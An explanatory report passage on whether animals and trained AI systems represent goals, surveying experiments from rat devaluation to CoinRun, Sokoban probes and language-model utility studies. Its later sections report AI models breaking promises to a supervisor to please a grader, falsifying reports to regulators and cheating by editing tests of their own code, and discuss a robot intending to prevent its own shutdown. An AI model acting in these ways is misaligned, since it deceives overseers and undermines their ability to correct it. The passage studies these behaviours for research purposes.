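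There is good evidence that some brains represent value in this way. In experiments by Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher, monkeys chose between two targets by looking at one, and received juice. Before the monkeys moved their eyes, activity in a brain area that controls eye movements varied with how much reward each target was likely to bring. In 1996 Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover reported that rats could trade off sugar solution against rewarding electrical stimulation of the brain, even when one option included some of both. Shizgal and Conover concluded that an orderly choice between such different things *must* depend on a common scale.

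Spurrett defends only the weaker claim that a common scale is a good solution. He expects animals to use it for only some choices, because comparing every option with every other is demanding. An animal might rank foods in detail but flee whenever danger passed a certain threshold, without comparing fleeing with anything else.

If Spurrett is right, animals have good reason to represent value, but it doesn't follow that they represent goals. An animal could store a value for each action without any record of what the action leads to, as a model-free learner does. Such an animal would be the reverse of a car's navigation system, which has a destination but doesn't value it. By the definition used so far, the animal would still be running routines, though it would choose between them by their value.

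### A primate that cannot combine what it knows

In *Human Minds*, the philosopher David Papineau illustrates another limitation of separate routines. He imagines a primate that shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws any apples within reach at predators. One day a predator appears and there are no apples on the ground. The primate could get some by shaking a tree, but it doesn't, because only hunger makes it shake trees. In a sense it has the information that shaking produces apples and that throwing apples repels predators, but it can't put the two together.

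Natural selection could add a third routine if some of the primate's ancestors happened to shake trees when they saw predators. The primate might also shake a tree by accident during an attack and learn from the result. But it can't derive the third routine from the other two. Papineau thinks this is true whether the routines are inborn or learned through reward.

Papineau considered whether human minds are distinctive because other animals never combine information to do something new. He found that even simple Pavlovian association is a counterexample. A dog that approaches food when hungry, and often hears a bell before food arrives, will start to approach when it hears the bell, even if neither it nor its ancestors had ever gained anything by doing so. The dog behaves as if it had combined "the bell means food" with "approaching food leads to eating".

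This kind of novelty is limited because the dog only transfers an old action to a new signal. The dog had already learned that approaching leads to eating, whereas the primate has never made itself safe by shaking a tree.

Anthony Dickinson's thirsty rats favoured pulling a chain that had produced a sugar solution, although doing so had never before relieved their thirst. Dickinson took this as evidence that rats reason with beliefs. Papineau thinks associations are enough to explain it. On his account, things that regularly precede a reward become rewarding themselves, so the rats acquired a desire for the solution while they were hungry, and a tendency to pull the chain when they felt it. They later drank the solution while thirsty, and from then on thirst also triggered the desire.

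Papineau suggests that the primate could solve its problem the same way. Suppose hunger triggers a desire for apples, and the primate has become disposed to shake trees when it has that desire. If the sight of a predator also triggers the desire, the primate will shake a tree when threatened.

This shows that an animal can combine what it knows without anything like sentences in its head. But the solution adds a desire for apples, which is more than another routine. Both hunger and danger can trigger this desire, and it can activate whatever behaviour has produced apples in the past. That comes close to a goal representation. The primate can now combine its two routines because this state stands for the outcome of one and the starting point of the other.

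Papineau would say that the primate represented outcomes all along. He counts a drive as representing whatever outcome it has the function of producing, so even a hungry fish represents food. This is partly a difference in terminology, but the primate with the acquired desire can do something the original one can't, however we use the word "represent".

Learning by watching others is harder to explain by association, because the observer neither performs the action nor gets the reward. Japanese quail can learn in this way that an action produces an outcome, although this difficulty had led Papineau to wonder whether only humans could. In experiments by Thomas Zentall and his colleagues, quail watched another quail peck at a treadle or step on it, and copied the action only if they had seen the other bird get food for it.

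The quail also had to be hungry while they watched, not just later when they had access to the treadle. This is odd if they had simply learned that pecking produces food, since they could have used that knowledge whenever they became hungry. One possible explanation is that the sight of another bird eating is itself rewarding to a hungry quail and strengthens its tendency to copy what it has just seen. Another is that quail don't pay attention when they aren't hungry. Papineau leaves the question open.

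Such cases make it risky to infer goals from flexible behaviour alone. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* makes this point about research on animal minds in general, arguing that scientists often treat flexibility as the best evidence of abilities such as planning, but that nobody has systematically defended the connection and that simpler mechanisms can often explain the same behaviour.

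### Does it matter what is inside?

Daniel Dennett's work suggests that if an animal had a table so complete that it behaved exactly like an animal with goals, it might not lack anything. We take what he calls the *intentional stance* towards something when we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. On his view, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way.

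Dennett still thinks that goals describe something real. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement a stockbroker makes while phoning in an order for shares. If that is all they can do, they will miss that the stockbroker could have placed the same order with completely different movements. These different movements belong to a real pattern, which we can only see by treating the stockbroker as someone who wants to buy shares.

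But we can take the same stance towards a thermostat, which behaves as though it wanted the room to be at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, thinks that describing it this way is instructive but false. The thermostat's switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, which explains everything it does without any need for a goal of 68 degrees. Bennett concludes that we should attribute goals to a system only if they unify a set of behaviours that no single mechanism explains.

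He applies this test to a chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue. We might naturally suppose that it wants to eat the fly and thinks that this is how to do it. We would be inclined to give up that explanation, and say "Oh, so that's all it was!", if we found one fairly simple mechanism that linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement.

An animal that runs, climbs, digs, swims or keeps still to get food, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells, is a much better candidate for goal-directed behaviour. These behaviours may have nothing in common except that each is likely to lead to food. If we know the animal wants food, we can predict that it will go after a rabbit, even if we can't predict its movements. Bennett's test allows for degrees, so an animal with a few feeding mechanisms would be an intermediate case. A frog that uses its tongue for crickets and its jaws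 for worms is probably one.

Christopher Peacocke objects that a creature with only one way of catching flies can still have intentions. Bennett replies that this depends on what triggers the movement. If the same kind of stimulus always triggers it, he is willing to deny that the creature has a goal. If the creature makes the same movement in response to many different kinds of evidence that a fly is there, it can pass the test.

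Under Bennett's test, it would be informative to say that the animal with 2,000 rules is trying to get food, even though none of its rules represents food. The rules that get it food connect many different situations with different movements, and may have nothing else in common. Its hunger even comes close to passing Ward's test, because it leads the animal to eat through different behaviours in different circumstances.

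Both tests are good ways to tell when it is *useful* to describe an animal as having a goal. To find out whether the animal represents a goal, we also have to know what it does when something changes that its rules don't cover. If the food moves to an unfamiliar place and the animal sees it there, an animal that represents food can use this information with any of its routes, while the animal with the table can only follow its existing rules.

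If the second animal's table covered every situation, no behavioural test could distinguish the two animals, but they would still work differently. Erasing the value that the first animal gives to one food would stop it pursuing that food everywhere, while no single change to the second animal's table would have the same effect. We would also explain the first animal's behaviour by what it expects to get, and the second's by whatever process produced its rules.

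### Success and mistakes without a represented goal

Some researchers think biology should define goal-directedness without referring to what is inside the organism. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) define it by norms of success. On their account, a process is goal-directed if it can happen at the right or wrong time, in the right or wrong place, or to the right or wrong extent. They argue that this doesn't require the organism to *have* a goal or an intention.

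One of their main examples is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that help to start a clot, respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that injuries to blood vessels normally expose. Hill and colleagues call such an indicator a *marker*. Because platelets respond to the marker and not to the injury itself, they can make mistakes. A fatty deposit in an artery can expose the same sequence when there is no injury, and the resulting clot may block the artery.

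The end of a meal works similarly. Nutrients can take hours to reach the tissues that need them, so an animal that kept eating until they arrived would eat far too much. Mammals stop earlier, partly because the stomach has stretched. Learning can also create new markers, as when a sound comes to signal food.

This account explains how behaviour can be mistaken even if the animal represents nothing. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake because the strike didn't get it food, whatever the signal from its eye means. The account also seems to exclude the marble in the bowl, because a marble that gets stuck halfway down hasn't made a mistake.

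A routine can succeed or fail, but the standard of success comes from what the organism needs, not from anything the organism represents as good. Platelets would respond the same way if clotting were harmful. An animal that represents value has a second standard, and the two can conflict. When a rat avoids a harmless sugar solution because it was once ill after drinking it, the rat is mistaken about what is good for its survival but succeeds in avoiding something it represents as bad.

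## Do trained AI systems represent goals or run learned routines?

Researchers can examine an artificial neural network far more closely than a rat. They can record everything that happens inside it, alter any part of it and put exact copies of it in different situations. They also know what earned it reward in training, but that doesn't show whether the network represents a goal, because a learned routine could have earned the same reward.

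A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, a program scores what the network does and changes the weights so that actions with high scores become more likely. The score depends on the network's actions, not on the internal process that produced them.

Suppose a network steers a robot through mazes in which the seeds are always on the right. Training might produce weights that make the robot turn right at every fork, which is a routine. It might instead produce weights that represent the seeds and compute a route to them. A third possibility is a mixture that turns right in familiar mazes and searches in unfamiliar ones. All three would collect the seeds and get a perfect score. Which one training produces may depend on which is easiest to learn.

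A *learned goal* is a goal that an artificial system acquires in training without anyone writing it in. Researchers can test whether a network has one by changing its environment after training or by examining its internal workings.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The classic example of changing the surroundings uses a small network that plays CoinRun, a video game where the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and wins by touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the network on many different levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the network still dodged and jumped competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent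 keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for.

The network may have had the goal of reaching the end of the level. But it could also have learned to press the right arrow, and to jump when an obstacle came close, without any state that stood for the end of the level. Both explanations fit its behaviour in training and in the test. Moving the coin can show whether the network was heading for the coin or the end of the level, but not whether it had a goal or a learned routine. It would be more informative to block the way right and see whether the network went left to get round the obstruction.

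Langosco and colleagues count such a network as goal-directed because they define goals by behaviour. Their definition compares how likely a path would be from an agent pursuing some reward with how likely it would be from a "device" that simply maps situations to actions. In a small grid, they calculated a 99.99% probability that a program that walked to where its target used to be was an agent, and a probability of about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. This tests for outcome-directed behaviour, which a routine can also produce.

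In another test, the network could pass through the wall at the end of the level, and it ran through all 114 times it got there. So it probably didn't have the goal of reaching the wall. It could still have had the goal of getting as far right as possible, though a routine of running right explains the result more simply.

The training method also produced something like a value. It uses an "actor", which selects actions, and a "critic", which estimates the reward still to come. The critic's estimates shape the actor during training, but the actor doesn't use them when it plays. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave much higher values to the end of a level than to the rest of it, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the wall was permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept running. Similarly, an overtrained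 rat keeps pressing the lever for a food it has come to dislike. The critic is evidence of a stored value, but it attaches that value to what is on the screen and need not predict any outcome. The actor's behaviour isn't good evidence for a represented outcome or value.

Another experiment used mazes containing keys and chests. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it then spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. An agent with the goal of having keys might do this if it mistook the pictures for real keys. But the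 behaviour also resembles the way ants drag anything smelling of oleic acid out of their nest, including live nest-mates.

More varied training largely corrects the CoinRun agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent improved greatly when they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which a network trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to collect them wherever they were. Varied training changes which outcome the behaviour brings about, but it doesn't show that the network represents that outcome. The sight of a coin might trigger the network's approach as a moving insect triggers a frog's strike.

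### Plans inside a Sokoban player

AI researchers also use "model-free" in a broader sense, for any agent whose designers didn't give it a separate model of its surroundings. Such an agent might still learn to predict outcomes, and looking inside its network can provide better evidence of whether it does.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that one model-free agent had learned to plan. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

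Bush and colleagues guessed that, for each square, the agent might track the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible value for each. They recorded the network's activity during 3,000 games and trained *linear probes* to predict these values from that activity. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can't do much planning itself. On new games, these probes did much better than probes given only the board.

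Together, the predictions for all the squares look like a plan, with chains of arrows linking boxes to targets. The chains grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and several can grow at once. In some games the agent first plans an obvious route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the plan they read from its activity matched its later actions more closely.

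A probe can detect information that a network never uses, so the researchers also altered the plans. They designed levels in which either the agent or a box could take a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. They changed its internal activity to represent "never" for squares on the short route and a step in the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size in random directions. The table shows the average success rates for 200 levels of each kind.

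| Layer altered | Agent takes long route | Same, with random changes | Box takes long route | Same, with random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent represents where it and the boxes will go, and that these representations guide its moves. The representations also developed at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra thinking time. The agent therefore represents outcomes, though its designers gave it neither a model nor a planning procedure.

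The experiment doesn't show that the agent represents how good those outcomes are, because Bush and colleagues changed the route without changing the value of putting the boxes on their targets. They describe the agent as evaluating its plans because it replaces some that are blocked or could be better. But it could do this by checking whether a plan leads to a solution, much as a car's navigation system rejects a closed road. To test whether the agent represents value, they could have made one target worth less than the others and checked whether the agent changed its plans without practising on the new levels.

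### Looking for plans in a language model

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to predict text and then usually get further training, often with reward. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a search for plans inside one such model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model received each grid as text, including the position of its destination, and chose one step at a time.

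The experimenters used probes to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the more complex probes identified the contents of about 70% of squares. On average, they placed the destination less than two squares from its true position. About 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right on the reconstructed one, so many of the model's errors may have come from an inaccurate picture of where things were.

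Another decoder tried to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. Using activity from after the model's reasoning, it got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 42% using activity from before it and 25% for random guessing. Activity from before the reasoning was more useful for longer plans. With it, the decoder got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. But a path through a grid often continues in the same direction, and a decoder that had learned only this would also do better than guessing.

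The evidence that the model used these representations is also weaker than for the Sokoban agent. The experimenters replaced some of the model's activity with activity recorded when it processed a grid with the agent or destination elsewhere. Its moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. Replacing activity in a single layer where the probes had worked had no effect. The study therefore gives some evidence that the model represented an outcome, but it didn't test whether the model represented that outcome's value, because the prompt specified the destination.

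The model also sometimes picked up keys it didn't need. When a key was necessary to open a door, the model collected it and reached its destination in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The experimenters suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This association could be a learned routine that interferes with the goal in the prompt, or the model may have wrongly predicted that the key would be useful.

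### What a general agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain a *world model*. A world model, in their sense, predicts how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

1. The agent's surroundings have a finite number of states, and it can get from any state to any other.
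2. The probabilities of moving between states depend only on the current state and the action, and they don't change over time.
3. The agent sees the current state completely and has at least two possible actions.
4. Someone gives the agent a goal, which can be a sequence of up to *n* steps or a choice between sequences. The agent then selects its actions by a fixed rule with no randomness.
5. For every such goal, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. The number δ is its maximum failure rate.

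The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, and we offer it two goals to choose from. The first is met if the door opens on more than 30 of the robot's next 100 pushes, and the second if it opens on 30 or fewer. A competent robot will choose whichever goal is more likely to be met. By repeating the question with other numbers and finding where the robot's choice switches, we can estimate how often the door opens without looking inside the robot.

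If P is the true probability of some change and P̂ is the estimate extracted from the agent, the error is at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a change that happens half the time, the model's error is at most 0.1 if the agent is perfect and can handle goals of 51 steps. The same limit holds for an agent that succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible agent, if it can handle goals of 201 steps. An agent that often fails must therefore still contain an accurate model if it can pursue long sequences of goals.

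Richens and colleagues also proved that this doesn't apply to agents whose goals depend only on the immediate result of their next action. Even complete knowledge of such an agent's behaviour might reveal nothing about these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion also holds when an agent can't observe everything.

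Richens and colleagues present the theorem as a reply to Rodney Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour doesn't require a model of the world. The theorem counts against that view for very general agents, but not for Brooks's own robots, which had a few built-in activities and couldn't take on whatever goal someone gave them. It doesn't apply to the CoinRun agent either, because that agent couldn't take on arbitrary goals.

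The theorem also doesn't show how the agent uses the information, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. If an enormous table of rules chose well enough for every situation and goal, we could work out the probabilities from it. The table would then contain a world model in the theorem's sense without predicting anything. But a network, like a rat, is unlikely to acquire such a table. The theorem therefore makes it more plausible that general agents represent outcomes, but doesn't prove that those representations guide behaviour.

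An agent can also have a world model without valuing any outcome. In the theorem, each goal comes from outside the agent, which only has to achieve it. The agent could put equal effort into filling a bath or emptying it, depending on what someone asked for, without treating either as better. In the notation of the seeds-and-water example, the theorem is about the probabilities P(o|a), not the values V(o).

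### Do models try as hard as they can?

If an agent cared about a goal, we might expect it to use its full abilities to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which an agent does this:

GD = (actual result − result of random actions) / (result with full use of its abilities − result of random actions)

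A score of 1 means the agent did as well as its abilities allowed, so an agent with poor abilities can still score 1. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It didn't know their heights, which ranged from 5 to 10 centimetres, but it could measure them any number of times with a noisy instrument. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well while building them. Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres, the simulation predicts 17 and the model's towers average 16.5. The model's score is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

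They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most didn't make full use of their abilities, and all of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, so the score seems to measure something fairly stable, although the results may not hold for newer models.

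The experiment measures how effectively a model's behaviour serves a given outcome, but its scores are not evidence that the model represents that outcome or its value. A model with goals could still score low because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, training may also have taught it to keep its answers short or finish quickly, which would discourage repeated measurements. A high score doesn't establish that a model has goals, since even a thermostat makes full use of its abilities if it always switches the heating on at the right moment.

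### Preferences that fit together

If a model represents how good various outcomes are, its choices between them should be consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked a model which of two outcomes it would prefer and required it to answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

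They then looked for numbers, called utilities, that would reproduce each model's choices. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that the model prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y* is then:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts 0 into a probability of 50% and 1 into about 84%. So if two outcomes have the same average utility, the model should choose each half the time, and it should choose the one with the higher average more often as the difference grows.

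Utilities described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes. Larger models also tended to value a gamble at close to the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Linear probes could predict utilities from the models' internal activity, and were more accurate for larger models.

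These results are some evidence for a represented value, but consistent answers can have other causes. A list of house prices ranks houses consistently, but the list doesn't prefer any of them. Similarly, a language model could rank outcomes by how favourably people tend to write about them. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models are more alike, and they suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text. They regard the utilities as more than copied opinions because the utilities have so much structure and predict answers to open questions. But those answers are still about imaginary situations, in which the model neither gets the outcome nor has to give anything up for it.

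Another problem is that the question format has no option for being indifferent or having no view. A model that always answers "A" will look indifferent once the experimenters combine the two orders, although the content may not have affected its answers.

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They inferred this rate from curves fitted to the model's choices about different numbers of lives, and they note that the model may deny having such a preference if asked directly. We would need to see what it does when its actions have consequences to know which answer, if either, reflects a value that guides it. The probes don't settle this, because detecting a utility in a model's activity doesn't show that the model uses it to choose.

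### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

When a model is trained with reward, a program called a *grader* often scores its answers. The model could learn to do what its users or developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what people want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed the grader and other authorities wanted. They trained the models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described these wishes. The documents didn't show any AI system acting on the wishes, so the models couldn't just copy the behaviour. The researchers couldn't just describe the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a model may recognise this as a test. One model reasoned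 that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

For each comparison, the researchers made two copies of a model. One copy learned that the grader wanted one thing and another party, such as the company's leadership, wanted the opposite, while the other copy learned the reverse. The copies should behave alike if the model is indifferent to both parties, and differently if it follows the grader.

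The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that didn't include safety training. Each model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. The table shows how often the models broke their promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
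|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was therefore much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. In one case, it recalled that the leadership treated broken promises as failures, reasoned that the grader would test its code, and broke its promise. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a test where models could falsify reports to regulators.

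They also studied trivial programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the models became more likely during training to side with the grader against users, leadership or European law, though the increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. Their choices between the other authorities changed much less.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, each to please a different authority. The method generally identified the right authority, though on three of the four tests the version trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests of their own code. With that training, the average effect of the grader's preferences on a choice of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage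 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

These experiments resemble outcome devaluation. The experimenters teach the agent something new outside the task, then test whether its behaviour changes before it can learn from the new consequences. The two copies with opposite beliefs are like the two groups of rats with aversions to different foods. A fixed routine of breaking promises would not change in this way.

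But the documents changed which action the model expected to earn the grader's approval, not the value of that approval. In the seeds-and-water example, this is like moving the seeds to the other side of the maze, not like making the animal thirsty. The results therefore support the view that a represented outcome, the grader's approval, guides what the model does. They are less direct evidence that the model represents that outcome as valuable. When the grader and the leadership disagreed, the late model followed the grader, as if the grader's approval mattered more to it. But it might have learned to do whatever it predicts a grader will reward, without representing approval as worth having.

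Devaluation is also a cleaner manipulation in one respect, because training on documents changes the same weights that produce the model's behaviour and might have side effects. Højmark and colleagues argue that differences between the documents can't explain why the effect grew during training, and they found no other good explanation. But the o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

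Højmark and colleagues summarise Anthropic's tests of its own models, which provide further evidence that models represent their graders. A monitor of internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Altering Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. These results again suggest that a represented outcome guides behaviour, but they don't show how much the model values that outcome.

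A closer equivalent of devaluation would leave a model believing that the grader rewards finished tasks, but teach it that the score no longer has any effect, for example because someone deletes it unread. Højmark and colleagues distinguish between models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to their weights. A model of the second kind that used this information should break fewer promises even before it had any practice under the new conditions. A model that carried on as before might be pursuing approval for its own sake or acting out of habit. To tell which, experimenters would have to find a way to make approval itself unattractive to the model, as illness made sugar unattractive to the rats.

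## Do artificial agents with learned goals have intentions?

The late version of o3 usually broke its promise when it believed that graders rewarded finished tasks. Whether it *intended* to please the grader depends on what counts as an intention. The least demanding accounts require a pattern in what an agent would choose, and the most demanding require desires that the agent acquired and adjusted over time.

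### Outcomes that would change the choice

The computer scientists Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once that action was also guaranteed to produce the outcome.

Their first example is Alice, who waters her plants. If the plants' growth is worth 5 to her and the effort of watering is worth −1, watering is worth 4 overall and staying indoors is worth 0. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, staying indoors would be worth 5 and she would do that instead, so she intends them to grow. Watering also wets the path, which she doesn't care about. If the path were certain to get wet anyway, staying indoors would still be worth 0 and she would still water the plants, so she doesn't intend to wet the path.

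This simple version fails when an agent has several reasons. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Each benefit is worth 4 to her and the gift costs 5, so giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. Getting one of the benefits without giving would be worth only 4, so the simple version implies that she intends none of them. But getting any two without giving would be worth 8, which is more than giving is worth. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sets of outcomes that would make not giving at least as good as giving if Alice got them anyway, and count an outcome as intended if it belongs to such a set. All three benefits qualify, but the charity's newsletter, which Alice gets as a side effect, does not.

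The definition also covers means. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine and prevent anyone from switching it off before it has finished. It intends each of these steps, because it could stop working towards any step that was certain to happen anyway. A robot could therefore intend to stay switched on even if nobody had given it that goal.

In the main version of the definition, what an agent intends depends on how the agent itself represents the world. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle. This version requires the agent to represent what its action causes and to assign the result some utility. The utility is only a number that ranks results, so Quinn's man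 intends the radios to be on, although he sees nothing good in it.

A second version uses only behaviour. It agrees with the first if the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning roughly that it keeps choosing well when its surroundings change. Few real agents are like this. An overtrained rat might keep pressing a lever even if the same food arrived without pressing. A model-free learner might also keep pressing at first and stop only after practice. The behavioural test is therefore most informative before the agent can relearn, as in outcome devaluation experiments. An agent following a complete table of rules could still pass the test without representing anything.

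### Foreseen harm

Ward and colleagues also describe Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He knew this would happen, but he didn't intend it, because he would still have wanted to start the fire if the car had been going to be destroyed anyway. Criminal law may still count the car's destruction as intended. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, draws on English and American law to distinguish *direct intent*, which covers what someone aims at, from *oblique intent*, which covers side effects they know are practically certain.

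The standard example is a person who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect insurance. They don't aim to kill the passengers, but they know the passengers will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. Courts can treat this as sufficient for murder. An exception applies to someone whose purpose is to prevent the harm in question, such as a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing the fall will cause serious injury.

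Direct intent doesn't require success to be likely. An assassin who fires from very far away and happens to hit the target still intended to hit it. Direct intent also covers the means to an end. In a 1960 English case, a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official.

The law doesn't require the intended result to be desirable either. In a 1976 case, an English judge described intent as a decision to bring something about, whether or not the accused desired it. Ashton gives the example of dental patients, who aim to have a tooth pulled to avoid toothache later, though hardly anyone finds the extraction desirable. This shows that a means can be undesirable, but the patient presumably still sees some good in avoiding toothache.

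Ashton expects algorithms to cause more harm as a side effect than as a goal. Oblique intent, which covers foreseen side effects, is easier to establish in one respect, because a court doesn't have to identify the algorithm's goal. But the algorithm must have foreseen the harm, and a model-free learner can master a game without predicting the result of any move. Such a learner could cause great damage without direct or oblique intent.

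Ashton points out that we can look inside an algorithm, whereas one English trial judge told a jury that they could not take the top off a man's head to see what he intended. Inspecting it may be straightforward if the program stores explicit predictions. It is harder with a neural network, because a probe may find a prediction without showing that the network used it.

### From minimal agency to acting for reasons

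These definitions presuppose an agent. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) asks which trained systems are agents. He begins with Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts if it has learned to respond to an internal state because that state tracks something in its surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition.

AlexNet is a network that learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected this pattern to the answer "panda". Butlin thinks it is a mistake to call AlexNet an agent. Its training supplied the correct answer for each picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next.

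A reinforcement learner, by contrast, gets only a reward, and its actions affect what it meets next. To do well, it has to learn that some actions are worth taking for what they make possible. Butlin calls this sensitivity to *instrumental value*. One common method, Q-learning, adjusts the stored value of an action in proportion to this error:

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, Q(s, a) is the old estimate for taking action *a* in situation *s*, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation. The discount factor γ (gamma) makes later rewards count for less.

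Suppose a player can take a coin worth 1, which ends the game, or open a door to a room with treasure worth 10. Opening the door earns nothing by itself. Once the player has learned that taking the treasure is worth 10, the error for opening the door, with γ = 0.9, is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Over repeated games, the learned value of opening the door rises towards 9 and exceeds that of taking the coin. The player now opens the door because doing so has led to treasure, although it may have stored only a value for each action and nothing that represents the treasure.

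Butlin thinks this is enough for minimal agency. On his view, a goal comes from a system's history of learning or selection, as biological purposes do for Millikan, so an agent can have a goal without representing it. In this report's terms, such an agent may still be running a learned routine, in which case it wouldn't have an intention even in the broad sense.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that some reinforcement learners go further and act for reasons. These systems use a model of their surroundings to search forward through the possible results of their actions. We can set out the argument as follows:

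1. Such a system represents which situations its actions lead to and how valuable those situations are.
2. It uses this information to choose what to do.
3. Given the system's goals, the fact that an action leads to a valuable situation counts in favour of that action.
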